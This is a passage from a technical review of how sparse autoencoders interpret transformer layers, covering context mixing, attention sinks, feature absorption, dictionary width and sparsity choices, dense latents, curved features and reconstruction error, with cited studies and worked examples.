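| Late layers | Likely next words, such as "had" or "was" | Likely next words, such as "cows" or "tractor" |

In the middle row, a latent for farming could fire on "farmer", "moved" and "his". An analyst would have good reason to call the latent mixed after seeing only those three tokens, but not after reading the whole sentence.

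### How much of a vector comes from elsewhere

The most detailed measurement is for an older model. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, studied BERT-Base, which has 12 layers and reads the text on both sides of a word. They measured how strongly the vector $e_j$ at position $j$ responds to a small change in each input token $x_i$, and expressed this as a share of the total:

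$$c_{i,j} = \frac{\lVert \partial e_j / \partial x_i \rVert}{\sum_k \lVert \partial e_j / \partial x_k \rVert}.$$

A token's median contribution to its own position was 30.6% after layer 1, 14.4% at layer 6 and 10.7% after layer 12. Passages averaged 58 tokens, so the other 57 contributed an average of about 1.5% each at layer 6. The token itself was still the largest single contributor in most cases, but not for 18% of tokens at layer 6 or 30% in the last two layers. Among the other tokens, close neighbours contributed most at every depth, and distant words contributed more in the later layers.

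The vector for "bank" can evidently take in a great deal of context and still be identifiable as "bank". Brunner and colleagues trained a linear map to pick out a vector's original token from among those in the same passage, and it was right 93% of the time even at the last layer.

*Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021) uses a different method and estimates that mixing accounts for 15 to 20% of each attention step in BERT's middle and deep layers. At 17% per layer, $0.83^6$, or about 33%, of a vector would still come from its own token after six layers, more than twice the 14.4% above. This method measures the length of the vectors being added, while the earlier one measures sensitivity to small changes, so neither figure is the single correct amount of mixing.

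Attention weights alone don't reliably measure how much information a position receives from other tokens. Brunner and colleagues proved that when a text has more tokens than a head's value vectors have dimensions, infinitely many sets of weights produce the same output. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) adds that the other parts of a layer also affect how much information mixes between tokens.

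*Priors in Time* reports a related figure for two newer models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.1-8B. It measures how much of the variance in a token's vector lies in the space spanned by the vectors of the tokens before it. With 500 earlier tokens, the share was up to 80%, far above the roughly 22% of a random direction that 500 vectors would capture in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions.

The 80% figure measures overlap, which can occur without copying. Two words in one legal contract may have similar vectors because attention copied content from one to the other, or because both are typical legal words. Either way, a large part of a vector is shared with its context and so is unlikely to be specific to the word at that position.

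Some of this context is stored at tokens that an analyst would normally skip. *LLM-Microscope* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk et al., 2025) found that articles, commas and other minor tokens carry surprisingly much information about the preceding text. Removing these tokens, even just the irrelevant ones, consistently lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and BABILong-4k, a test of reasoning over long texts. Part of the drop may occur because the remaining text is unnatural. Still, when a latent for a paragraph's topic fires on a comma, that is not necessarily an error in the dictionary.

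### Standard dictionaries favour the current word

Standard SAEs seem to describe less of this context than the vectors contain. *Priors in Time* splits the activations over a text into a part that changes slowly from token to token and one that changes quickly. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the latents of three standard SAE designs scored 0.35 to 0.37 against the slow part and 0.54 against the fast part. An alternative method predicts each vector from its context and describes the remainder separately. Its predicted component scored 0.75 against the slow part. The dictionaries came from a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers (the paper gives both 12 and 15 as the layer number).

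In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) changed the training loss instead. For a fifth of the latents, the loss favored similar activations on adjacent tokens of one passage and different activations across passages. They trained dictionaries of about 16,000 latents, with an average of 20 active per token, at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 8 of the 12-layer Pythia-160M.

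Probes on the new latents were much better than probes on standard ones at identifying which exam subject and question a token came from, and about as good at identifying parts of speech. So the vectors already contained the information about context, but ordinary training had given it few latents of its own. The usual scores didn't show this difference. In Gemma, explained variance stayed at about 75% and the average autointerpretability score at 0.83.

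Bhalla and colleagues joined four unrelated texts, including a biology question and an article about *Animal Farm*, and plotted the most active latents token by token. Most switched on and off near the joins, but some kept firing in later, unrelated texts. They suggest that the model retains the earlier context. If so, a biology latent that is active on a word about *Animal Farm* correctly describes the vector at that position, even though it seems unrelated to the word.

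### One concept on many different words

The best-known example of an abstract latent comes from a middle layer. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) trained three dictionaries, the largest with about 34 million latents, on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. Anthropic has not published the model's number of layers. In all three dictionaries, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance.

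Nearly all of one latent's strongest activations are on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. The latent also fires on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, and on each one it has the highest average activation of any latent. It even fires on pictures of the bridge, although the dictionary was trained only on text.

A list of the tokens it fires on would therefore contain pieces of words in several scripts, with almost no spelling in common, even though they all refer to the same bridge.

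To see what the latent does, Templeton and colleagues clamped it, or held its strength at a chosen value while the model ran. When they set it to ten times its normal maximum, the model began to identify itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. This is good evidence that later layers treat the direction as representing the bridge. But a strength that high never occurs in ordinary text, so the experiment provides little evidence about how much the latent matters at normal strengths.

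Weak activations are less specific and also occur for other San Francisco landmarks and for similar bridges and monuments. Templeton and colleagues list several possible reasons. The model may use activation strength to represent confidence, related ideas may partly activate the concept, the dictionary may separate features imperfectly, or overlapping directions may interfere. Only the last two would be the kind of entanglement that concerns an analyst.

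### A test for abstract and polysemantic latents

A high autointerpretability score can't settle whether a latent is abstract or mixed, partly because of the bias towards strong activations and current tokens. The checks that Templeton and colleagues ran on another latent, which responds to errors in computer code, come much closer to a proper test. In general form, the steps are:

1. *Keep the concept and change the words.* The latent fired on a misspelled variable, "rihgt", in Python. It also fired on similar bugs in C and Scheme, so it was not specific to one language.
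2. *Keep the words and change the concept.* The same misspelling in an English sentence did not activate it. That rules out a general typo detector.
3. *Try the neighbouring concepts.* The latent also fired on division by zero and on invalid inputs, where nothing is misspelled. "Typos in code" was therefore too narrow, and "errors in code" fitted better.
4. *Change the latent and watch the output.* Clamping it high on correct code made the model produce an error message. Clamping it low on faulty code made the model predict the output that the code would have given without the bug.

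A polysemantic latent should fail this test in a recognisable way. One neuron in *Towards Monosemanticity* responds to Korean text, academic citations and two other kinds of text. Any single description that covers all four also covers a huge amount of text on which the neuron doesn't fire. A narrower description, such as "Korean text", misses most of the cases where it does. For an abstract latent, one description should predict both where it fires and where it doesn't.

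The fourth step helps when the inputs look unrelated. If a latent stands for one concept, changing it should have the same kind of effect in every context, as with the error latent. If it combines two concepts, changing it might promote citations in one context and Korean words in another. This step isn't enough on its own, because two unrelated concepts can share an output, as the password cracker and the Gospel author share the name John.

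Passing the test is stronger evidence than failing it. A latent may fail because it is mixed, or because nobody has thought of the concept that unites its examples. It is also harder to show that a latent fires on *all* cases of a concept than that it fires *only* on those cases. To check whether a latent fires only on its concept, Templeton and colleagues used Claude 3 Opus to rate about 1,000 activations per latent from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). They had no comparable method for checking whether it fires on all cases, because an unbiased sample of text about a concept is hard to collect.

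Another of their latents responds to names of functions that perform addition. It fires on "bar" when a function with that name adds two numbers, but not when the function multiplies them. It also fires if "bar" merely calls another function that does the adding. When the latent was clamped high, the model evaluated a function that multiplies 1 by 2 and answered 3. The token "bar" doesn't indicate what the function does, so that information has to come from the function's definition earlier in the text.

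### Where language-independent latents appear

Templeton and colleagues chose the middle layer because they expected to find abstract features there, but they didn't compare it with other layers. Work on multilingual models that does compare layers partly supports their choice.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes experiments using cross-layer transcoders to follow text in different languages through a model. The researchers used entropy to measure how evenly the model's internal activity was spread over languages. Across the layers, entropy followed an inverted U, rising sharply in the middle layers, where the model represents meaning in a form shared across languages. A small set of frequently active latents in the final layers then controls the output language.

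*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) places the shared latents somewhat earlier. In the 16-layer Llama 3.2 1B, latents shared by 9 to 15 languages were concentrated in the early to middle layers. Latents shared by two to eight languages were mostly in the middle to late layers, as were the 540 language-specific latents the study found among two million.

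The two accounts agree that language-specific processing is prominent late in the model and that shared latents are common somewhere before that, but they differ about the early layers. This may be because a latent can be shared across languages without being abstract. For example, a latent for digits or commas could fire in 15 languages without representing any shared meaning. The Golden Gate Bridge latent is a much better sign of abstraction because the words it fires on differ from language to language.

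### One word with several meanings

The cases so far involve different words for the same concept. In *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) tested the same word with different meanings. They used 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word. The word keeps its meaning in half of the pairs and changes it in the other half, as with astronauts in "space" and the "space" between someone's teeth. For each pair, they checked whether the same latent was most active on the shared word in both sentences.

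The ideal dictionary uses the same top latent when the meaning is the same and different ones when it differs. *Specificity* is the share of different-meaning pairs that get different latents. *Recall* is the share of same-meaning pairs that get the same latent, and *precision* is the share of same-latent pairs whose meanings really match. The F1 score combines the last two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

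In the 12-layer GPT-2 small, specificity improved from around layer 6 onwards, even though reconstruction error and L0 got worse. This is consistent with attention gradually adding the context that determines a word's meaning. A middle-layer dictionary can therefore score worse on the standard metrics while separating meanings better.

Minegishi and colleagues also compared dictionaries trained on different parts of the fourth layer. The dictionary trained on attention outputs had much higher specificity than those trained on the MLP and the residual stream, but a lower F1 score. A made-up example with 100 pairs of each kind shows how that can happen.

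| Dictionary | Same latent, same meaning | Same latent, different meaning | Specificity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| B | 30 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 0.90 | 0.43 |

Dictionary B rarely assigns the same latent to two uses of a word, whether their meanings differ or match. Its latents may respond to finer details of the context, or they may just be inconsistent. A dictionary that picks latents at random will almost never pick the same one twice, so its specificity is close to perfect. Minegishi and colleagues confirmed this with a random SAE and recommend looking at all the scores together.

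The result for depth has the same problem because it rests on specificity. Deeper layers may separate meanings better, or their top latents may vary more for some other reason. Some evidence also conflicts with the result. Shi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models*, associate latents that settle the meaning of single words with early layers, and latents for sentence-level patterns with later ones. Their examples from Pythia-160M are a latent for visual media that peaks early and one for expressions of time that grows stronger with depth. Two latents are limited evidence, so the layer at which a model settles a word's meaning remains uncertain.

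### What attention layers write

Dictionaries trained on attention outputs show more directly what attention moves. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on the concatenated outputs of all the heads in a layer, taken before the output matrix $W_O$. They did this for every layer of GPT-2 small and for single layers of two other models.

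Three kinds of latent kept turning up:

- *Induction latents* predict that a sequence will repeat. One fires on a word that was followed by "board" earlier in the text, such as the second "black" after "blackboard".
- *Local context latents* track the immediate surroundings, for example whether the current sentence is a question.
- *High-level context latents* track the topic, for example whether the text is about pets.

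The "board" latent is a particularly clear case of one concept appearing on many words. Depending on the text, it could fire on "black", "key", "card" or "clip", which would look random in a list. Kissane and colleagues wrote a simple rule for when "board" should come next by induction and compared it with the latent's activations in a two-layer model. Strong activations matched the rule closely. In a million tokens, they found 68 places where the rule applied but the latent did not fire, and "board" was clearly the wrong prediction in all of them.

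A second example comes from a well-studied task in which the model should complete a sentence such as "After John and Mary went out, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Earlier research had found that the model uses a positional signal at the second "John", but had not worked out what the signal was. Kissane and colleagues found three latents in layer 5 at that position that mattered for the prediction. All three seemed to respond to a repeated word that had earlier stood next to "and", on one particular side.

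They then tested this without the dictionary by replacing the attention outputs at the second "John" with outputs from altered sentences. When they changed the names and added filler text but kept each name on the same side of "and", the model retained 93% of its preference for the correct name, on a scale where deleting the outputs counts as 0%. When they changed only "and" to "alongside", it retained 43%. These latents on "John" are about where an earlier copy of the name stood, though an analyst might reasonably read them as being about the name itself.

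People examined 30 latents from each layer of GPT-2 small and judged about 80% of them interpretable. The average was 89% for layers 0 to 5 and 71% for layers 6 to 11. Layer 8 had the lowest share, 60%, but with only 30 latents the true value could be anywhere from about 41% to 77%. As with the residual stream, interpretability looks more like it declines with depth than dips in the middle.

The heads mix unrelated roles much more than the latents do. For each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, Kissane and colleagues inspected the ten latents to which the head contributed most. All ten were closely related for only 14 heads, so they estimated that at least 90% of heads are polysemantic. Heads in layers 4 to 9 dealt with more abstract content than those in earlier or later layers.

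The estimate depends on human judgment about which latents are related, and a person could miss a common pattern. But the researchers confirmed one case by deleting attention heads. The latents for head 10.2 suggested that it copies digits from earlier in the text and helps complete web addresses. Deleting this head hurt performance on both tasks more than deleting any other head in layer 10.

A polysemantic head doesn't imply polysemantic latents. For example, a head that copies whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current word handles thousands of different words, but a dictionary can give each one a clean latent. The 90% figure is therefore a reason to avoid interpreting middle layers head by head, but not to expect their dictionaries to fail.

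### The first token can distort a whole layer

Some heads put most of their weight on one token, often the first in the text, regardless of that token's meaning. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. A common explanation is that a head's weights must add up to 1, so a head with nothing useful to copy has to put its weight somewhere harmless.

The vector at a sink is often very large. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that the first token's vector grows abruptly at one layer and then points in almost the same direction regardless of the text. Attention sinks appear in the layers that follow.

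One such vector can dominate the statistics of a middle layer. Suppose a text has 1,000 tokens, of which 999 have vectors of length 10 and the first has a vector of length 1,000. The squared lengths add up to 99,900 for the ordinary tokens and 1,000,000 for the first, so about 91% of the total lies along the first vector's direction, even if the other 999 vectors are as varied as ever.

*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) found this effect in six models working on school mathematics problems. Earlier research had shown that middle-layer activations seem to be compressed into a few directions and then spread out again. The study shows that the compression and the attention sinks appear together, when the first token's vector becomes huge, and identifies that vector as the main cause.

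This could explain why a single direction dominated the variance at layer 12 of Pythia-410M, and why Braun and colleagues found so many latents clustered around one direction. In both cases, much of the dictionary's capacity may be going to a vector that carries almost no information about the text.

Researchers disagree about whether sinks depend on these huge vectors. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* treats sinks as a consequence of the vectors. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, found that the two usually occur together because of where most modern transformers apply normalisation, and that they stop occurring together when the design changes. Both could be right, since the vectors may cause sinks in standard models but not be needed for them in others.

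The near-constant direction is a problem for a dictionary under either account. An analyst can check how serious it is by recomputing the variance and the reconstruction scores without the first token. If the layer still looks compressed, the cause lies in the ordinary tokens.

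## Where the dictionary's assumptions do not fit the activations

An SAE can make a layer look entangled even when the features in that layer are simple. Training finds the latents that rebuild the activations most cheaply, and these match the model's features only if the activations have a suitable form. A standard SAE works best under four conditions:

- Each feature has one fixed direction and varies only in strength.
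- Few features are active on any one token.
- Features occur independently of each other.
- The dictionary's L0 is close to the number of features that are really active.

Ordinary text violates all of these assumptions to some degree. The word "short" always starts with S, so those two features are not independent. Every token has a position in its sentence, so position is not a sparse feature. The days of the week form a cycle, which takes more than one dimension to represent. Nobody knows the right L0, the average number of latents that should be active per token.

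### Why a latent for "starts with S" skips "short"

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) examines cases where one feature always comes with another. At layer 3 of the 26-layer Gemma 2 2B, it reports a latent that seems to detect words starting with S. This latent fires on most such words but not on "short", where a separate latent for "short" fires.

The model still has the spelling information at that token. The "short" latent points only slightly in the "starts with S" direction, with about a fifth of the main latent's overlap. But it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes about as much of that direction as the main latent does elsewhere. When the model had to give the word's first letter, deleting the "short" latent cut the logit lead of S over the other letters by more than 6. Deleting any other latent had an effect of less than 0.5. Deleting the "short"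 latent made no significant difference once its "starts with S" component had been removed.

This is absorption, in which a specific latent takes over some cases of a general one. A short calculation shows why training favours it. Let $w_1$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $w_2$ the direction for "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. The activation is $w_1$ on other S words and $w_1 + w_2$ on "short". Chanin and colleagues consider a family of two-latent dictionaries, with $\delta$ anywhere from 0 to 1:

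$$u_1 = w_1 - \delta w_2, \quad u_2 = w_2, \qquad d_1 = w_1, \quad d_2 = w_2 + \delta w_1,$$

where $u_i$ is the direction the encoder reads for latent $i$ and $d_i$ is the direction the decoder writes. On "short", the two strengths are $1 - \delta$ and 1, and the reconstruction is

$$(1-\delta)\,w_1 + (w_2 + \delta w_1) = w_1 + w_2 .$$

So the reconstruction is perfect for every $\delta$, and it is also perfect on the other S words. But the strengths on "short" add up to $2 - \delta$. If 1% of tokens are "short" and 9% are other S words, the average penalty is

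$$0.09 + 0.01\,(2 - \delta),$$

which falls from 0.11 to 0.10 as $\delta$ goes from 0 to 1. At $\delta = 1$, the "starts with S" latent no longer fires on "short" at all.

The calculation lets $d_2$ grow to a length of $\sqrt{2}$, but many SAEs fix the length of every direction at 1. The "short" latent would then have to fire at a strength of 1.41, which still adds less to the sparsity penalty than two latents firing at 1 each. A penalty on the number of active latents also favours full absorption, because one latent fires instead of two.

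The proof compares only dictionaries within this family, so it doesn't show that absorption occurs in the best possible dictionary. Dorrell's more general result is that an optimal dictionary has no nested pairs, so it can't contain both a "starts with S" latent and a "short" latent that fires only when the first one does. Splitting the general latent into specific ones and absorption both avoid such pairs, because both produce latents that never fire together.

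The two directions in the calculation don't overlap, so absorption can occur without superposition. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with four features at right angles in a 50-dimensional space. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one feature occurred only alongside another.

Absorption can also be partial. In a variant where the specific feature occurred with the general one 95% of the time, the general latent still fired when both were present, but at a strength of 0.67 instead of 1. A latent's weak activation at a token may therefore mean that another latent encodes part of the feature, even though the model represents the feature at full strength.

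In Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues found more absorption in wider and sparser dictionaries, but no obvious pattern by layer. Their measure stops working after layer 17, because by then attention has copied the first letter to the position where the model will answer. So there is no evidence that absorption is worse in middle layers, but the test covers only first letters, which depend on the current word. Absorption could well be worse for the broader properties that middle layers represent, such as topics, which have many special cases.

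### A training loss that prevents absorption

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, changed the loss so that absorption would no longer pay. They put the latents in a fixed order and required the first few thousand to rebuild the activation on their own. If $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents, the main part of the loss is

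$$\sum_{m} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert^2, \qquad m = 2{,}048,\; 6{,}144,\; 14{,}336,\; 30{,}720,\; 65{,}536 .$$

Suppose latent 100 represents "starts with S" and latent 40,000 represents "short". Only the largest of the five dictionaries contains latent 40,000. If latent 100 did not activate on "short", the reconstructions from the four smaller dictionaries would lose the "starts with S" direction, and the error would count four times.

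These dictionaries were trained at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, a middle layer. With an L0 of 40, their absorption rate was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for an otherwise similar BatchTopK dictionary (a TopK variant that limits the average number of active latents over a batch of tokens). The new dictionaries needed one latent per first letter, while the BatchTopK ones spread each letter over three. The new dictionaries explained 70% of the variance, compared with 72% for BatchTopK, and took about 50% longer to train.

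Both dictionaries describe the same activations, so the difference in absorption must come from how the dictionaries were trained. This is direct evidence that an apparent problem at a middle layer can come from the dictionary.

Whether Matryoshka dictionaries are better in general is less certain. Shi and colleagues point out that the nesting imposes a hierarchy in advance, so finding one in the dictionary doesn't show that the model uses it. Bussmann and colleagues also report large gains on two tests of how well a dictionary isolates a concept, but a later audit advised against using either test. On one of the tests, a set of perfectly correct latents scored lower than 11 of 35 trained dictionaries. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that nesting doesn't guarantee that another training run will produce the same useful latents.

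### Dictionaries that are too wide or too narrow

Splitting occurs when a wider dictionary replaces one latent with several narrower ones. In one layer 0 dictionary, Chanin and colleagues found one latent for words starting with a capital L and another for words starting with a lowercase l. Such a split does little harm because an analyst can easily recognise both latents.

The narrower latents are not necessarily finer features of the model. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Makelov and colleagues in which the data consisted of two round clouds of points in 100 dimensions, with no finer structure to find. A dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed latents still achieved a lower loss than the best dictionary with two.

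The sparsity penalty can favor adding latents, partly for geometric reasons. Suppose a token activates two latents at right angles, with strengths of 3 and 4, for a total penalty of 7. A single new latent in the direction of the activation needs a strength of only $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$. Dorrell shows that with enough latents, the penalty can keep falling this way until each data point has its own latent. The number of latents in a dictionary therefore does not indicate the number of features in the layer, and a wide dictionary can make any layer look finely divided.

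A dictionary that is too narrow has the opposite problem, known as hedging, in which one latent blends features that tend to occur together. Take two features at right angles, each with a strength of 1, and let the second occur in 20% of the cases where the first does and never without it. If the dictionary has just one latent for both, which always fires at a strength of 1, the best direction for it is not $w_1$ but $w_1 + 0.2\,w_2$. The average squared error along $w_2$ is then

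$$0.2 \times 0.8^2 + 0.8 \times 0.2^2 = 0.16,$$

compared with 0.2 for a latent that represents only the first feature.

*Feature Hedging* (2025) tested a looser version, in which the second feature also occurs in 10% of cases where the first is absent. The latent still blended the two features under a weak sparsity penalty, but a strong penalty prevented this because the blended latent would have fired slightly more often. A dictionary with enough latents for every feature learned the correct features despite the correlation.

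Changing the width tends to replace one failure with another. If deeper layers contain more features, as the notes on the GPT-2 small dictionaries suggest, a fixed width would cause more hedging in the middle and late layers. That is a reasonable guess, but the toy experiments cannot test it because they have no layers. A latent that blends two correlated features may also be correct, since the model itself could store them together.

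### Too few or too many active latents

Setting L0 too low causes a similar problem. According to Shi and colleagues, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that it makes dictionaries merge correlated features, and concluded that many commonly used dictionaries have this problem. In the toy case of French legal text, if only one latent can be active, a merged latent reconstructs the activation better than a latent for either feature alone.

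Too high an L0 admits degenerate solutions, meaning dictionaries that reconstruct well but use more or less arbitrary directions. Suppose the activation is $(1, 0)$, from a single feature, and the dictionary may use two latents. It can rebuild the vector exactly as

$$0.625 \times (0.8,\, 0.6) + 0.625 \times (0.8,\, -0.6) = (1,\, 0).$$

Neither latent points along the feature, but nothing in the reconstruction error reveals this.

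The suitable L0 may depend on depth. In Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues found the cleanest first-letter latents at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in layers 0 to 12, and about 50 to 100 in layers 13 to 25. The estimates for Pythia-410M also rose between layers 4 and 12. If so, a set of dictionaries with the same L0 at every layer, such as the one for SmolLM2, could suit the early layers but merge features in the middle and later layers.

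This is one of the more plausible reasons middle layers could look more mixed than early ones. But Chanin and colleagues warn against reading an optimal L0 from their curves, because the results also varied from letter to letter. There may be no single best L0. Shi and colleagues report that, in synthetic data with known features, the L0 that gave the most accurate directions did not give the most accurate firing patterns.

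### Latents that fire all the time

Most dictionaries contain some latents that aren't sparse at all. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, call a latent dense if it fires on more than 10% of tokens. They tested whether dense latents are merely a fault of training:

1. Train an SAE at layer 25, the last layer of Gemma 2 2B, and identify its dense latents.
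2. Delete from every activation the part that lies in the space spanned by those latents.
3. Train a new SAE on what remains.
4. For comparison, do the same with an equal number of ordinary latents.

The new SAE learned almost no dense latents, while the comparison SAE still learned many. If training produced dense latents regardless of the data, both SAEs should have learned many. The residual stream must therefore contain something that an SAE can represent only with latents that fire often.

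Still, not every dense latent is necessarily a feature. Sun and colleagues suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse features, and that others span the right subspace but point in the wrong directions within it. They could explain fewer than half of the dense latents they found.

Many dense latents come in pairs that point in opposite directions, largely because an ordinary SAE's strengths can't be negative. A quantity that varies in both directions therefore needs two latents. Dorrell shows that, for a single quantity and a weak penalty, the optimal dictionary uses one latent if the quantity is active less than half the time and two opposite latents otherwise. The pairs disappear when the SAE allows negative strengths. An analyst can usually read such a pair as one signed quantity.

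Sun and colleagues sorted the latents they could explain into six types.

| Type | What it follows | Where in Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text | Sentence and paragraph latents mainly before layer 10; text latents throughout |
| Meaningful word | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, as opposed to words like "the" | Early layers |
| Context-binding | The main idea of the current passage | Middle layers |
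| Nullspace | Directions with little direct effect on the choice of next token, some of which control how certain the prediction is | Studied at layer 25 |
| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | Dense only at the last layer |
| Principal component | The direction of greatest variance | Usually one opposite pair |

The types of dense latents shift with depth from the structure of the text to its meaning and then to the model's output. The share of latents that are dense hardly changes between layers 5 and 23, then rises in the last two layers. So dense latents aren't unusually common in the middle layers, but they are harder to name there than usual.

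Context-binding latents are the main reason middle layers can look entangled. At layer 12, one pair of opposite latents seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for its buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. A list of the strongest examples from many texts would make either latent appear to mix unrelated topics.

Sun and colleagues tested these pairs by pushing the model's activations towards one latent or the other and generating a continuation of the text. They then used a language model to classify which latent's examples the continuation resembled. For the 11 pairs with the strongest effects, all from layers 12 to 17, the classifier gave no clear answer in only 2 to 5% of cases when the examples came from the same text, compared with 53 to 80% when they came from other texts.

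The model may use these directions to keep track of whatever the current topics are, much as a variable in a program can hold different values. If so, the latents are mixed because the model uses the directions this way, and a better dictionary could not give them a fixed meaning. Of the failures in this section, this one has the clearest connection to middle depth. But Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the pairs could also stand for some very abstract property that nobody has named.

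### Features that curve

Some properties don't fit on a single line. According to Shi and colleagues, several models represent the days of the week as points on a circle, with Sunday next to Monday. A circle lies in a plane, so two numbers describe any point on it, but sparsity favors using more than two latents. Four latents pointing up, down, left and right could describe the whole circle, but a point halfway between two of them needs both, at a total strength of 1.41, while a single latent pointing directly at that point needs a strength of only 1.

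For the seven days, this produces at most seven tidy latents. A continuous quantity is harder. If $N$ latents are evenly spaced around a circle and only one can fire, the worst-placed point loses a share of its squared length equal to

$$\sin^2\!\left(\frac{\pi}{N}\right),$$

or 19% with seven latents and 2.4% with 20. The dictionary can keep improving by adding latents, although the curve itself has only two dimensions.

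Shi and colleagues describe this pattern in Llama-3.1-8B. For five kinds of dictionary, reconstruction of a curve kept improving until the number of latents was far greater than the curve's number of dimensions. When the curve represented calendar years, most of the dictionaries learned some latents for decades and others for the last digit. A last-digit latent might fire on 1947, 1987 and 2007, which would look like an odd mixture to anyone who didn't know about the curve.

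A circle in the activations doesn't prove that the model computes with it. GPT-2 small has clear circles for days and months, yet it answered only 8 of 49 test questions about days and 10 of 144 about months. The evidence that models use the circle is stronger for Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, where replacing just the circular part of an activation had most of the effect of replacing the whole layer. A rival explanation is that the circle results from squeezing twelve correlated features, one for each month, into a small space. None of this evidence is specific to the middle layers.

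### What the reconstruction leaves out

The part of an activation that a dictionary misses, sometimes called dark matter, might be expected to vanish as dictionaries grow. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, measured it mainly at layer 20 of the 42-layer Gemma 2 9B and layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. For Gemma 2 9B, with about 60 active latents, the variance unexplained by a dictionary of $M$ latents roughly followed

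$$0.186 + 2.708\, M^{-0.317}.$$

By this formula, a dictionary with 16,384 latents leaves 31% of the variance unexplained, one with a million leaves 22%, and no dictionary, however wide, leaves less than 18.6%.

The floor of 18.6% is extrapolated well beyond any width that was tested, and it may not exist. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Gao and colleagues on pure random noise, where the error shrank roughly as $M^{-0.04}$. At that rate, a dictionary 1,000 times as wide would have only about a quarter less error. If activations contain a noisy part like this, the error could keep falling too slowly to notice at any practical width.

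The fit also holds L0 near 60, and allowing more active latents reduces the error. The error floor does not measure superposition either. The lower bound on overlap between directions is about how well a linear readout can recover feature values, but an SAE is nonlinear and reconstructs the activation itself.

The part of an activation that the dictionary fails to reconstruct is far from random, at least in these models. Engels and colleagues fitted a linear map from activations to the dictionary's errors. Depending on the dictionary, the map predicted 15 to 72% of the variation in the error, averaged over coordinates. The error's squared size was easier to predict, with 70 to 95% of its variation explained. Larger dictionaries also tended to do badly on the same tokens as smaller ones.

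"Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders" attributes the part of an SAE's reconstruction error that can be linearly predicted from the activation mostly to features the dictionary hasn't learned yet and dense content it can't capture sparsely. This part shrinks as dictionaries get wider. The rest may consist largely of errors the SAE introduces, for example by giving a latent slightly the wrong direction or strength.

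At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, this second part stayed about constant as dictionaries grew. It fell somewhat at layers 5 and 19 of the smaller model and layers 9 and 31 of the larger. This rare direct comparison between middle layers and others suggests that larger dictionaries help less in the middle. But Engels and colleagues call the difference uncertain because far fewer dictionaries were available at the other layers.

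Their evidence about what the second part contains is suggestive but not strong. A new SAE trained on it left 59% of its variance unexplained, compared with 54% for one trained on the predictable part, and its latents were about 5 percentage points less interpretable. Replacing the quick encoder with a slower search cut the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5% but hardly changed the second part, so a poor choice among the existing latents is unlikely to be the main cause of that part.

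Adding either part of the error back to the reconstruction improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to that part's size. Earlier work had found that SAE errors damaged predictions more than random changes of the same size. Engels and colleagues note that this gap disappeared in later work that used a fairer comparison, the difference between two real activations.

### Training on what the model does

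Braun and colleagues' ordinary SAE spent 593 latents on one nearly inert direction because its loss rewards low squared error. Their end-to-end SAE, which spent only two, replaces the squared error with a comparison of outputs:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\Vert\, p(\hat{x})\big) + \lambda\, S(f(x)).$$

Here $p(x)$ and $p(\hat{x})$ are the model's next-token distributions with the original activation and with its reconstruction, and KL measures how much they differ. A direction that later layers do not use contributes nothing to this loss, so training does not push the dictionary to represent it.

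If an attention sink causes that direction, the waste of latents should begin at the layer where the huge first-token vector appears and continue through the middle layers. The waste would then be only indirectly related to middle depth.

Conversely, a small part of an activation can account for most of its effect on the model's output. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Gurnee and colleagues that used directions chosen for their effect on the output. For a typical concept, the best 16 of these directions captured only 6 to 7% of the variance of its vector. When the researchers swapped that part for the matching part of another concept's vector, the second concept appeared among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the rest of the vector instead achieved this in only 5%.

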